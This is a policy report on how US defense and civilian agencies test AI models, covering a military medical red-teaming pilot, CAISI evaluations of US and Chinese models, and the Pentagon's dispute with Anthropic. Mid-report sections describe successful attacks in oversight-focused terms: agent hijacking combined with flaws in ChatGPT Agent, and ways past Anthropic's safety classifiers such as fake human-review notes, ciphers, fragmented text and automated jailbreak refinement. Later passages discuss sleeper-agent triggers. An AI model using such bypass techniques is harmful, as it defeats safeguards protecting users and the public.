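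More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health care analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They compared three popular language models in two possible uses: summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as an advisory chatbot. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

A Pentagon spokesperson gave more details in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). The organizers asked volunteers from the military health system to imitate real situations, such as summarizing a patient's record or asking for clinical advice, but with invented patients. Reviewers inside and outside the project examined the plans in advance. The organizers kept participants anonymous and hid the models' names from them. The findings included demographic bias that could affect military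 health care, but the spokesperson gave no examples.

Hiding the models' names during the test was sensible, because a clinician who likes one company's chatbot may grade it more gently. That doesn't explain why CDAO kept the names secret afterward. Without them, a hospital can't tell whether the findings apply to a model it uses.

Participants were instructed to behave like doctors and patients, so this exercise looks more like operational testing than red-teaming. Such testing is useful for a hospital, which mostly needs to know what goes wrong in ordinary work. But CDAO hasn't publicly explained how the findings were judged, for example whether a second clinician had to confirm each one.

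Other medical projects have published more about their judging. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), on the safety of medical language models, describes a set of about 10,000 hostile questions in Chinese. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties helped check them. Any question the model failed five times went to a panel, where at least two licensed clinicians evaluated it. If the experts couldn't agree, the researchers removed or rewrote the question. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), clinicians and researchers from Toronto and elsewhere describe their own workshop.

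### What 800 findings can mean

Two hundred people produced 800 findings, or about four each. These figures don't show how often the models failed, because CDAO hasn't published the number of attempts. The rate would be 40% if each person tried ten prompts (2,000 attempts) and 1% if each tried 400 (80,000 attempts). Both calculations assume that each finding came from a single attempt, which may not be true.

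The count also doesn't distinguish 800 different faults from 40 faults that 20 people each reported. Nor does it indicate whether the reports were spread evenly over the three models or came mostly from one, or how serious the faults were, which could range from an awkward phrase to a fatal dose. If model A had 300 findings, two of them dangerous, and model B had 200, twenty of them dangerous, a hospital should worry more about B despite its lower count.

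A rate is much easier to use. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* cites an experiment in which clinicians judged GPT-4's draft replies to simulated messages from cancer patients. In 11 of 156 survey responses (7.1%), they saw a potential for severe harm. If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 12%. GPT-4 is now an old model and the patients were simulated, but readers can understand the number and another team can check it on a newer model.

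The medical pilot was probably large enough to produce such rates. Suppose each of 200 clinicians makes 30 attempts, divided equally among three models. Each model then gets 2,000 attempts. If one model makes a serious error in 2% of them and another in 3%, the difference is just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The uncertainty would be somewhat greater in practice, because one clinician's attempts tend to resemble each other, but testers could still distinguish a model with a 2% error rate from one with a 5% rate.

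Overlap between reports would be informative too. Suppose the organizers divide the clinicians into two groups that work separately. One group finds 60 distinct faults and the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second group has found half of the first group's faults, so it has perhaps found half of all the faults there are. That would put the total at 100:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the groups have found 80 different faults, which leaves about 20 undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For software faults the estimate is usually too low, because both groups tend to find the obvious ones, but it at least shows that the list is incomplete.

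If Humane Intelligence kept full records of the conversations, someone could still count the attempts, merge the duplicates and ask clinicians to grade the severity without running a new exercise.

### From findings to a benchmark

CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future products. These datasets could supply the missing rates. For example, if a chatbot left a penicillin allergy out of a summary, testers could keep the fictional clinical note and add a rule that a correct summary must mention the allergy. They could then make copies in which only the patient's age, sex or ethnicity differs, and run the same test on any new model. If a model omits the allergy from 9% of the women's summaries and 3% of the men's, the testers have measured a bias as well as an error rate.

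Testers need to choose the cases carefully, though. Suppose a model drops the allergy 10% of the time, at random, and testers run it once on each of 1,000 notes. It fails on about 100, and they make those notes the benchmark. If they run the same model on them again, it will fail on only about ten, so it will look far better although nothing has changed. To avoid this, testers should include notes that the model handled correctly, and run the old and new models on the whole set several times.

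CDAO would also have to choose between publishing the questions, which lets developers train on them, and keeping them secret, which prevents outside scrutiny. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring rules and some of the questions, and keep the other questions secret. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests that change over time.

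As of early December 2026, none of the datasets appears to be public, and neither does a full report by the organizers or the playbook that CDAO was writing to help other parts of the Pentagon run their own exercises. In November 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) still described the study as unpublished. CDAO may be using this material internally.

Military medicine has adopted a tool similar to what the clinicians tested. According to the Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026), the agency ran a trial from 31 October to 11 December 2025 of an AI system that records appointments and captures clinical notes, then introduced it in military hospitals and clinics worldwide in 2026. The agency described the trial as a success. It isn't publicly clear whether anyone tested the system for the problems that the 200 participants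 had found.

### Fewer names on the assurance side

CDAO's assurance work has become less visible since then. In February 2025, CDAO had a deputy for acquisition and assurance, and its organization chart included an assurance unit (CDAO 2025). The acting deputy, Bonnie Evangelista, left that year along with several other senior officials, and one official told DefenseScoop that the office was "clearly in crisis". By mid-2026, CDAO listed deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise and policy, but apparently none for assurance. In May 2026, its *AI Assurance* page contained only the words "Coming Soon".

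This doesn't prove that the testing stopped. The assurance staff may have moved to another unit, and the November redesign of the office's website removed most of the information that would settle the question. A source told Vincent that several senior posts were unfilled.

The contracts show only part of the spending. Kitware received $2.2 million for another year of work on its two JATIC toolkits. Scale signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $100 million for data preparation and model testing, according to MSPoweruser's *Scale AI wins $100M DoD ceiling contract*, but that figure is the maximum for possible orders, and not all of it would go to testing. The bounty's prize money was tiny by comparison.

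CDAO both promotes and tests AI. Both roles show in its announcement of the medical results, where it described further red-teaming as critical to "accelerating" its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. CDAO also decides how much of the results to publish.

### What civilian testers could use now

A civilian agency that uses image recognition, for example to find storm damage in aerial photographs, could install several of the JATIC tools today. It would need a programmer and a set of correctly labeled images. The Natural Robustness Toolkit is probably the best one to start with. CAISI could use the same tools on frontier models that accept images, as long as each question has a definite answer.

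The frameworks are easier to adopt because they are only documents. Civilian buyers could use the four levels almost unchanged, though they are most likely to neglect the level about users. That level matters less to CAISI, which usually wants to know what a model can do when unknown people use it.

A government agency could also use Scale's method on its own. For example, tax officials could write questions and answers about tax rules, have colleagues review them and keep the set hidden from developers. In 2026, NIST started a program that tests volunteers' models on unseen data, beginning with image analysis, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. The program might eventually be a good place for such test sets.

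Crowdsourced red-teaming is the most promising part for civilian use because it needs neither secret facilities nor special access to a model. A public hospital system could recruit its own doctors and nurses for an exercise like the military one, using invented patients. It should record every attempt, including those that found no problem, and have two clinicians grade the severity of each finding without knowing which model produced it. It should also name the models in the final report. These steps take few resources compared with the time of 200 clinicians.

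A large crowd is a poor choice for testing CAISI's main subjects. The center can't responsibly ask 200 volunteers to test whether a chatbot gives good instructions for making a nerve agent, because any volunteer who succeeded would then have the instructions. It needs a few vetted specialists for that. A crowd would be better for finding more ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice or discrimination. These affect many people, but CAISI currently has no clear mandate to address them.

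## Defense agencies as partners of the civilian AI testing center

Many of the government's vetted weapons specialists work for security agencies. In late 2024 the Biden administration tried to bring them into AI testing led by a civilian agency. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would deal with the companies and run most of the unclassified tests, while the NSA and the Energy Department would run classified ones. CAISI has since found serious flaws in commercial AI products, but neither it nor the companies appear to have credited the Pentagon with helping to find them.

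### How the 2024 memorandum divided the work

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), or NSM-25, divided the testing of frontier models by subject and by secrecy. It is no longer in force, but it is still a useful plan for which agencies could do which tests.

| Subject | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | The Pentagon's part |
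|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | CAISI | NSA | The NSA runs the classified tests |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI | Energy Department, as a pilot project | Other agencies consult it on a plan |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department | The NSA coordinates with Energy |
| Models acting on their own | CAISI | Nobody named | None named |

The NSA had 120 days to develop fast classified tests of how much a misused model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was to build automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and the legal and technical means to move a company's model into a secure facility. It then had 30 days to evaluate a model as delivered and, where appropriate, after extra training to make it more capable.

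The rest of the Pentagon had only a small role. Even for chemical and biological weapons, the Department of Homeland Security was to supply the threat information and the Energy Department the facilities. Biden also kept CAISI out of military purchases. An agency that wanted to use a model for national security had to evaluate it for that purpose itself.

Every agency that tested AI had to share its results with CAISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. CAISI would then pass any serious finding on to the developer. But if the NSA found that a model could break into a type of router through a weakness only the NSA knew about, CAISI would have to warn engineers who probably had no security clearance, and a warning without the details might be hard to act on.

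### The TRAINS task force

Less than a month later, on 20 November 2024, CAISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which it chairs, to coordinate this work. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the Pentagon (through CDAO and the NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

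The task force covers the subjects in NSM-25 and adds critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members agreed to lend expertise, equipment and other resources, develop new tests together, and hold joint red-teaming exercises. More than ten agencies had taken part by May 2026.

NIST hasn't attributed a particular benchmark, risk assessment or exercise to TRAINS in its main announcements about the group, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA lent CAISI an entire set of tests or only attended meetings. Some of the group's work may well be secret, but a membership list isn't evidence that the members contributed much.

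### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, MeriTalk reported. The most detailed published result of the work with OpenAI concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user.

CAISI's staff got early access to the agent so they could learn how it was built, and later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the flaws could, under certain circumstances, have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could use in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

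The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts behind that figure. Five successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%, while 500 in 1,000 would narrow the range to between 47% and 53%. The difference hardly matters to the user, because even at a 50% success rate, an attacker who gets three independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

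The attack also supports the argument by DARPA's Nathaniel Bastian that testers should look beyond the model, because neither the ordinary software flaws nor the hijacking would have been enough alone.

OpenAI credits CAISI's own staff, who combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security. They used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find its flaws. OpenAI mentions no defense agency, and the testers probably didn't need a classified network, since the target was a commercial product.

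### The filters around Claude

Anthropic gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), access to its Constitutional Classifiers. These are filters that detect attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The two institutes attacked several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they found:

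- A false note claiming that a person had already reviewed the material could get it past an early version of the filter.
- Ciphers and substituted characters could disguise a harmful request.
- Harmful text could also slip through in harmless-looking fragments, spread across a longer passage.
- One universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works for many different harmful requests, led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of patching that one hole.
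- An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one by improving it step by step.

Anthropic gave the testers far more access than a public account provides. They could use versions of a model that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected, read internal documents about the safeguards, and see the classifier's scores. A tester who sees the score fall from 0.97 to 0.81 knows that the last change helped and can keep going in that direction, while an attacker who sees only "blocked" learns almost nothing from a failed attempt.

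Testers with this kind of access find weaknesses faster, but their success doesn't show how easily an ordinary criminal would succeed. OpenAI makes the same point about UK AISI, which began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. UK AISI produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. By the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

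Anthropic doesn't separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's, and it gives no success rates. Both companies chose what to disclose, and mostly described problems they had already dealt with. Still, the flaws are specific enough to show that the testing was real, because a company gains little by making up a way around its own filter.

The source of the skills is clearer. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes a CAISI team with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity that worked with UK AISI. Anthropic praises governments for their knowledge of "intelligence analysis", which might suggest that security agencies helped, but it names only the two civilian institutes.

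### More than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

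If the count started with the agreements of August 2024, CAISI was completing about two evaluations a month, a respectable rate for a small office. But NIST doesn't break the number down by developer, subject or effort, so an evaluation could be an afternoon of benchmarking or several months of red-teaming.

Although the agreements are voluntary, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

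The agreements also allow testing in classified environments and allow evaluators from other agencies to take part, but NIST hasn't published how many of the 40 evaluations used a classified network, who owned those networks, or whether anyone from the Pentagon took part.

Testing on a classified network makes sense if the questions are secret, or if a good answer would be. But a secure network normally has no connection to the developer's servers, so the developer may have to hand over a copy of its model, which is probably the most valuable file it owns. That may be one reason the Energy Department's assignment in 2024 included finding legal as well as technical ways to transfer models.

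ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders may not learn much more soon.

### Testing Chinese models with university benchmarks

CAISI's most detailed published results are for Chinese models that anyone can download, or soon could. Tracking competition with China is one of its official priorities. These evaluations are the best place to look for contributions from defense agencies, because CAISI describes its methods in them.

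In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school and psychological testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance p that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

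p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

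The result shows why an independent tester is useful. DeepSeek's model looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it matched an eight-month-old one. CAISI didn't need a classified test to be independent. It had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, and two of them weren't public, so DeepSeek had less opportunity to train for them.

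It did much the same with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. But it never refused during ten longer tasks in which it had to develop a working attack and nobody stated a malicious purpose. Testing only the openly malicious requests would have made its safeguards look much stronger.

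CAISI's capability tests may understate the danger a model poses, because a refusal lowers the model's score even if it has the skill. The developers of the American models in the comparison had switched off the filters around them, but the models could still refuse because of their training.

The joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July 2026 examined cyberattacks in more depth. It used 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also put the model in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

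| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Strongest US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which proves it can be done. But ten attempts are too few for a good estimate of the success rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. NIST acknowledges that the network also had no active defenders and was built with a deliberate way in.

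Universities supplied much of the test material. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built the browser benchmark, and CAISI made another from hacking exercises on an Arizona State University platform. CAISI staff wrote the tests of software engineering and agent hijacking. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers. The published descriptions of all three evaluations name no defense partner. This is better evidence that there was none than the silence about the 40 evaluations, because a defense agency's test would be fairly easy to spot in a list of benchmarks and their makers.

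### A chemistry benchmark from a contractor

Cybersecurity may be an easy case, since universities and companies employ many people who know how to attack software. Chemical weapons are a harder subject for civilians. CAISI worked on them with Scale AI, which CDAO had hired in 2024 to work on tests for military language models. CAISI and Scale AI signed a research agreement in February 2025 and released the DualChem benchmark in October 2026.

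DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could make something useful or dangerous, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so this gap isn't due to chance. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous. Scale's researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find this pattern, FedScoop reported.

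These scores don't measure uplift, since a novice with a correct answer may still lack the equipment or ruin the reaction.

Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry and contributed expertise on risks, while Scale knew how to build tests. He didn't name an agency as the source of the government's expertise. A defense agency could have advised CAISI on which questions mattered, but there is no public sign that one did. Either way, a contractor and its chemists did much of the work.

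### NIST's own testbed, and other help

NIST also has testers outside CAISI. Since July 2026, its Information Technology Laboratory has run the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on unseen data. An organization with a suitable dataset, such as a hospital or fire department, can submit it with a task. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data. NIST plans to publish each model's name with its scores and their uncertainty, which is more than CDAO published after its medical red-teaming.

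AITE launched with three tests and results from one model, according to NIST's road map (2026). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* explains that the tests involve analyzing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them measures whether a model can help with an attack. NIST hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests and to protect sensitive data, but only unclassified data.

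AITE therefore shows that a civilian agency can keep a test secret without the Pentagon's help, but not yet that civilians can test for weapons knowledge on their own. CAISI could perhaps use AITE's design for questions that are sensitive but not classified.

CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, and an arrangement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy, according to NIST. Privacy software might someday let a tester run secret questions on a company's secret model without either side seeing what the other has. If that worked at the scale of frontier models, it would remove one reason to use a classified network.

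### What secret knowledge could change

Published work offers little evidence that CAISI needs the Pentagon's staff, computers or test methods for ordinary evaluations. The exception is classified threat knowledge, which can change what a score means.

Suppose making a certain weapon takes ten steps, and intelligence agencies know that past groups nearly always failed at step seven. Model A can explain every step except step seven, and Model B can explain only step seven. A public benchmark that counts all the steps equally would give A 90% and B 10%, but B may be more dangerous because it can explain the step that stopped past groups. CAISI can't weight the steps properly unless someone tells it which ones have stopped attackers.

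Security expertise can also come from outside the Pentagon. Anthropic worked with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories on a filter that detects dangerous nuclear conversations. The government supplied the nuclear expertise and Anthropic the technical skill, and Anthropic has used the filter on Claude's traffic. The company says early data suggest it works well, though outsiders can't easily check this. The collaboration is a clearer example of security knowledge reaching a commercial model than anything NIST has attributed to TRAINS.

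The Pentagon would be hardest to replace in testing for conventional military capabilities. An overseer might want to know whether a model could help an armed group plan an ambush or coordinate a swarm of drones. People with combat experience would be much better than chemists or software engineers at judging the model's answers. The NSA may also know about attacks on computer systems that no university has seen. But the NSA might want to use such attacks itself, so a civilian chair is a sensible safeguard when the agency helps decide what counts as dangerous.

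CAISI could settle much of this without revealing secrets by publishing how many of its evaluations used classified questions, how many ran on a classified network, which agencies sent evaluators, and how often the classified part changed its conclusion about a model. If that happened in one evaluation out of 40, defense help would be a useful extra, but if it happened in ten of the 40, CAISI could hardly do its job without it.

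## How the Pentagon checks the frontier models it buys

CAISI can test a frontier model before its release only if the developer agrees. The Pentagon can make testing a condition of buying a model. It has bought frontier models on a large scale since 2025 but has told the public very little about how it checks them. The fullest public description of its tests comes from a lawsuit brought by one of its suppliers.

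### Four contracts and a short answer

In July 2025 CDAO chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for intelligence, combat and office work. Each contract is worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon pays only for what it orders. CDAO didn't specify the missions, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

A reporter asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before signing. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an official replied that the Pentagon would assess the models' opportunities and risks while it built prototypes, and that it was "exercising risk management practices". The official declined to elaborate and didn't say directly whether CDAO had placed any orders. Anthropic, the only company to respond, mentioned its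 own safety testing and its models' places on public leaderboards but gave no details of tests done with or for the Pentagon.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of CDAO. He called the reply a missed opportunity. He argued that the official could have said, without revealing anything sensitive, that CDAO would work closely with the companies on testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their models' weights, which would let government testers do much more. Anthropic said it doesn't share its weights.

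Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had more basic objections. She argued that proper testing takes much longer than CDAO had allowed, that the halving of DOT&E's staff showed the Pentagon's priorities, and that the four models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She pointed to xAI's Grok, which had recently praised Hitler after xAI changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A developer can change the prompt without changing the model's weights, so testers need to repeat their tests when either changes.

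CDAO's answer has some merit, because the contracts paid for prototypes and nobody can test an agent for a supply office before it exists. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts may not need testing in advance, but warned that experiments have risks too. If staff train a model on secret data, outsiders may be able to extract some of it from the model's answers. A commercial model could also contain a "sleeper agent", hidden behavior that appears only in particular circumstances.

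### What the court record reveals

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026 over the dispute described below, and the case revealed some of what CDAO had not made public. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The evidence about testing comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector.

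Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. By Ramasamy's account, a new version reaches military users in these steps:

1. Anthropic trains a complete replacement, because it can't update a Claude model the way companies update ordinary software.
2. It provides the new model to the Pentagon or to one of the Pentagon's main contractors.
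3. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model's security and evaluate its behavior. They use prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare the answers with those of baseline models and of people.
4. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests, but doesn't run or supervise the evaluation.
5. The Pentagon approves the model for use. From then on, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users type.

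This is much like how DOT&E tests weapons, since the tasks resemble real ones and the manufacturer mostly stays out of the testing. The comparison with people is especially useful because a model that gets 6% of summaries wrong may be good enough for an office where analysts get 8% wrong, but not for one where they get 1% wrong.

We can be fairly confident that the Pentagon tested Claude before using it. Anthropic had an interest in making the tests sound thorough, but the Pentagon didn't rebut Ramasamy's account, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing. We know much less about how well the Pentagon tested Claude. Lin's order doesn't give the number of prompts, a passing score or an example of a model that failed, and it describes only the tests of Claude.

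### Thirty days to deploy

Hegseth put the Pentagon's AI work on a "wartime" schedule in the Department of War (2026) strategy of 9 January. He ordered CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and made meeting that deadline a "primary procurement criterion" for future models.

He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the policies that can block rapid fielding. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. Hegseth said barriers in areas such as testing and contracting are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

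The board can't waive DOT&E's legal duties, but it could presumably waive a test manual or CDAO's guidance. Waiving DOT&E's manual would matter little for frontier models, since the manual doesn't cover generative AI.

The argument for speed is that waiting is also dangerous. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If testers took nine months over each model and developers replaced their models every three, troops would always be about three versions behind. The older models would probably make more mistakes, which could make the troops less safe. The gap is also noticeable in office work. One official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce what took four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That is one person's impression, but even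 a much smaller difference would be worth having.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was an extraordinary pace for a department that had spent years building ways to test AI systems throughout their life cycle. She also noted that the strategy doesn't mention compensating controls, which are protections that make up for a waived rule. For example, the board could waive a test but limit the model to low-risk tasks until someone had done the test.

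Testing can last longer than 30 days, because the deadline is counted from public release and a large customer can ask to see a model earlier, as CAISI often does. Hegseth didn't forbid CDAO to reject a bad model, but the measurements he ordered mostly reward use. CDAO has to report how fast it deploys AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their mission. He also ordered benchmarks for a model's "objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological "tuning", but set no limit on how often a model may be wrong.

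### More users and more suppliers

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), up from 1.2 million in May. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform on 31 August. Officials had said in December 2025 that both would follow soon, but adding them took more than eight months despite the new urgency.

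Both products cleared Impact Level 5, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). This is the Pentagon's highest authorization for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data, and it doesn't test whether the products are accurate.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the number of frontier AI suppliers approved for the most secret networks rose from one to eight, and argues that the Pentagon didn't add evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match.

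Mistakes on those networks can be deadly. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven system to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran in early 2026. A 1% error rate would have meant about ten wrong targets in that day.

As a rough estimate, assume each supplier releases a new model every two months and a proper evaluation takes five people one month. Testing one supplier's models would then require an average of 2.5 full-time testers, and testing all eight suppliers' models would require 20. The true increase is probably smaller, because some of the eight, such as Oracle, mainly supply computing power. But the same model may need separate tests for planning, intelligence and targeting, which would add work.

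Kane and Chaudhry's case is plausible but hard to verify, because the Pentagon doesn't publish how many people test its frontier models.

They also aren't opposed to speed, and think the removal of old barriers was overdue. Their worry is partly practical, because troops may learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has mapped its weaknesses. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The figures are out of date, but such a wide range is a good reason to test each model separately.

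Waiving rules hasn't kept everything on schedule. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and hadn't explained why by mid-August.

### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. Anthropic allowed most military uses of Claude, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on permission for "all lawful uses" because it didn't want a supplier to have a veto over military operations. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

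Anthropic refused partly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, given its training and test results. The Pentagon could have checked this, for example by measuring in simulations how often Claude confused civilians with soldiers. Lin's order mentions no such test, and the two sides argued mainly about who should decide.

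Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. During the lawsuit, the Pentagon stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use and relied instead on the risk that the company would tamper with a future version.

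Two courts then reached opposite results under the two laws. This report's account of the appeals court's reasoning comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
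| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, even with good motives |
| View of new versions | Many suppliers could hide something in an update, so the risk isn't special to Anthropic | The Pentagon needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
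| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

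The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts, although the NSA reportedly started using a newer one in April. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that depending on a single model had been a mistake in any case, since any developer can fall behind. He added that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He gave no test results to support these impressions, though they may be fair.

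### Could a test have settled it?

The Pentagon has a sound technical reason to fear a sabotaged update, because random tests easily miss rare failures. If a hidden trigger phrase occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, a test of 3,000 random prompts has about a 3% chance of including it. In 2025, when CDAO was buying from four companies at once, Khlaaf warned about sleeper agents in all commercial models.

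But the same reasoning applies to every supplier. The Pentagon conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the difference was that officials didn't trust Anthropic. No test of Claude could have shown whether that distrust was justified. If the Pentagon is worried about hidden triggers, it should look for them in all its suppliers' models. Buying from several companies helps only if the Pentagon can notice when one of their models misbehaves.

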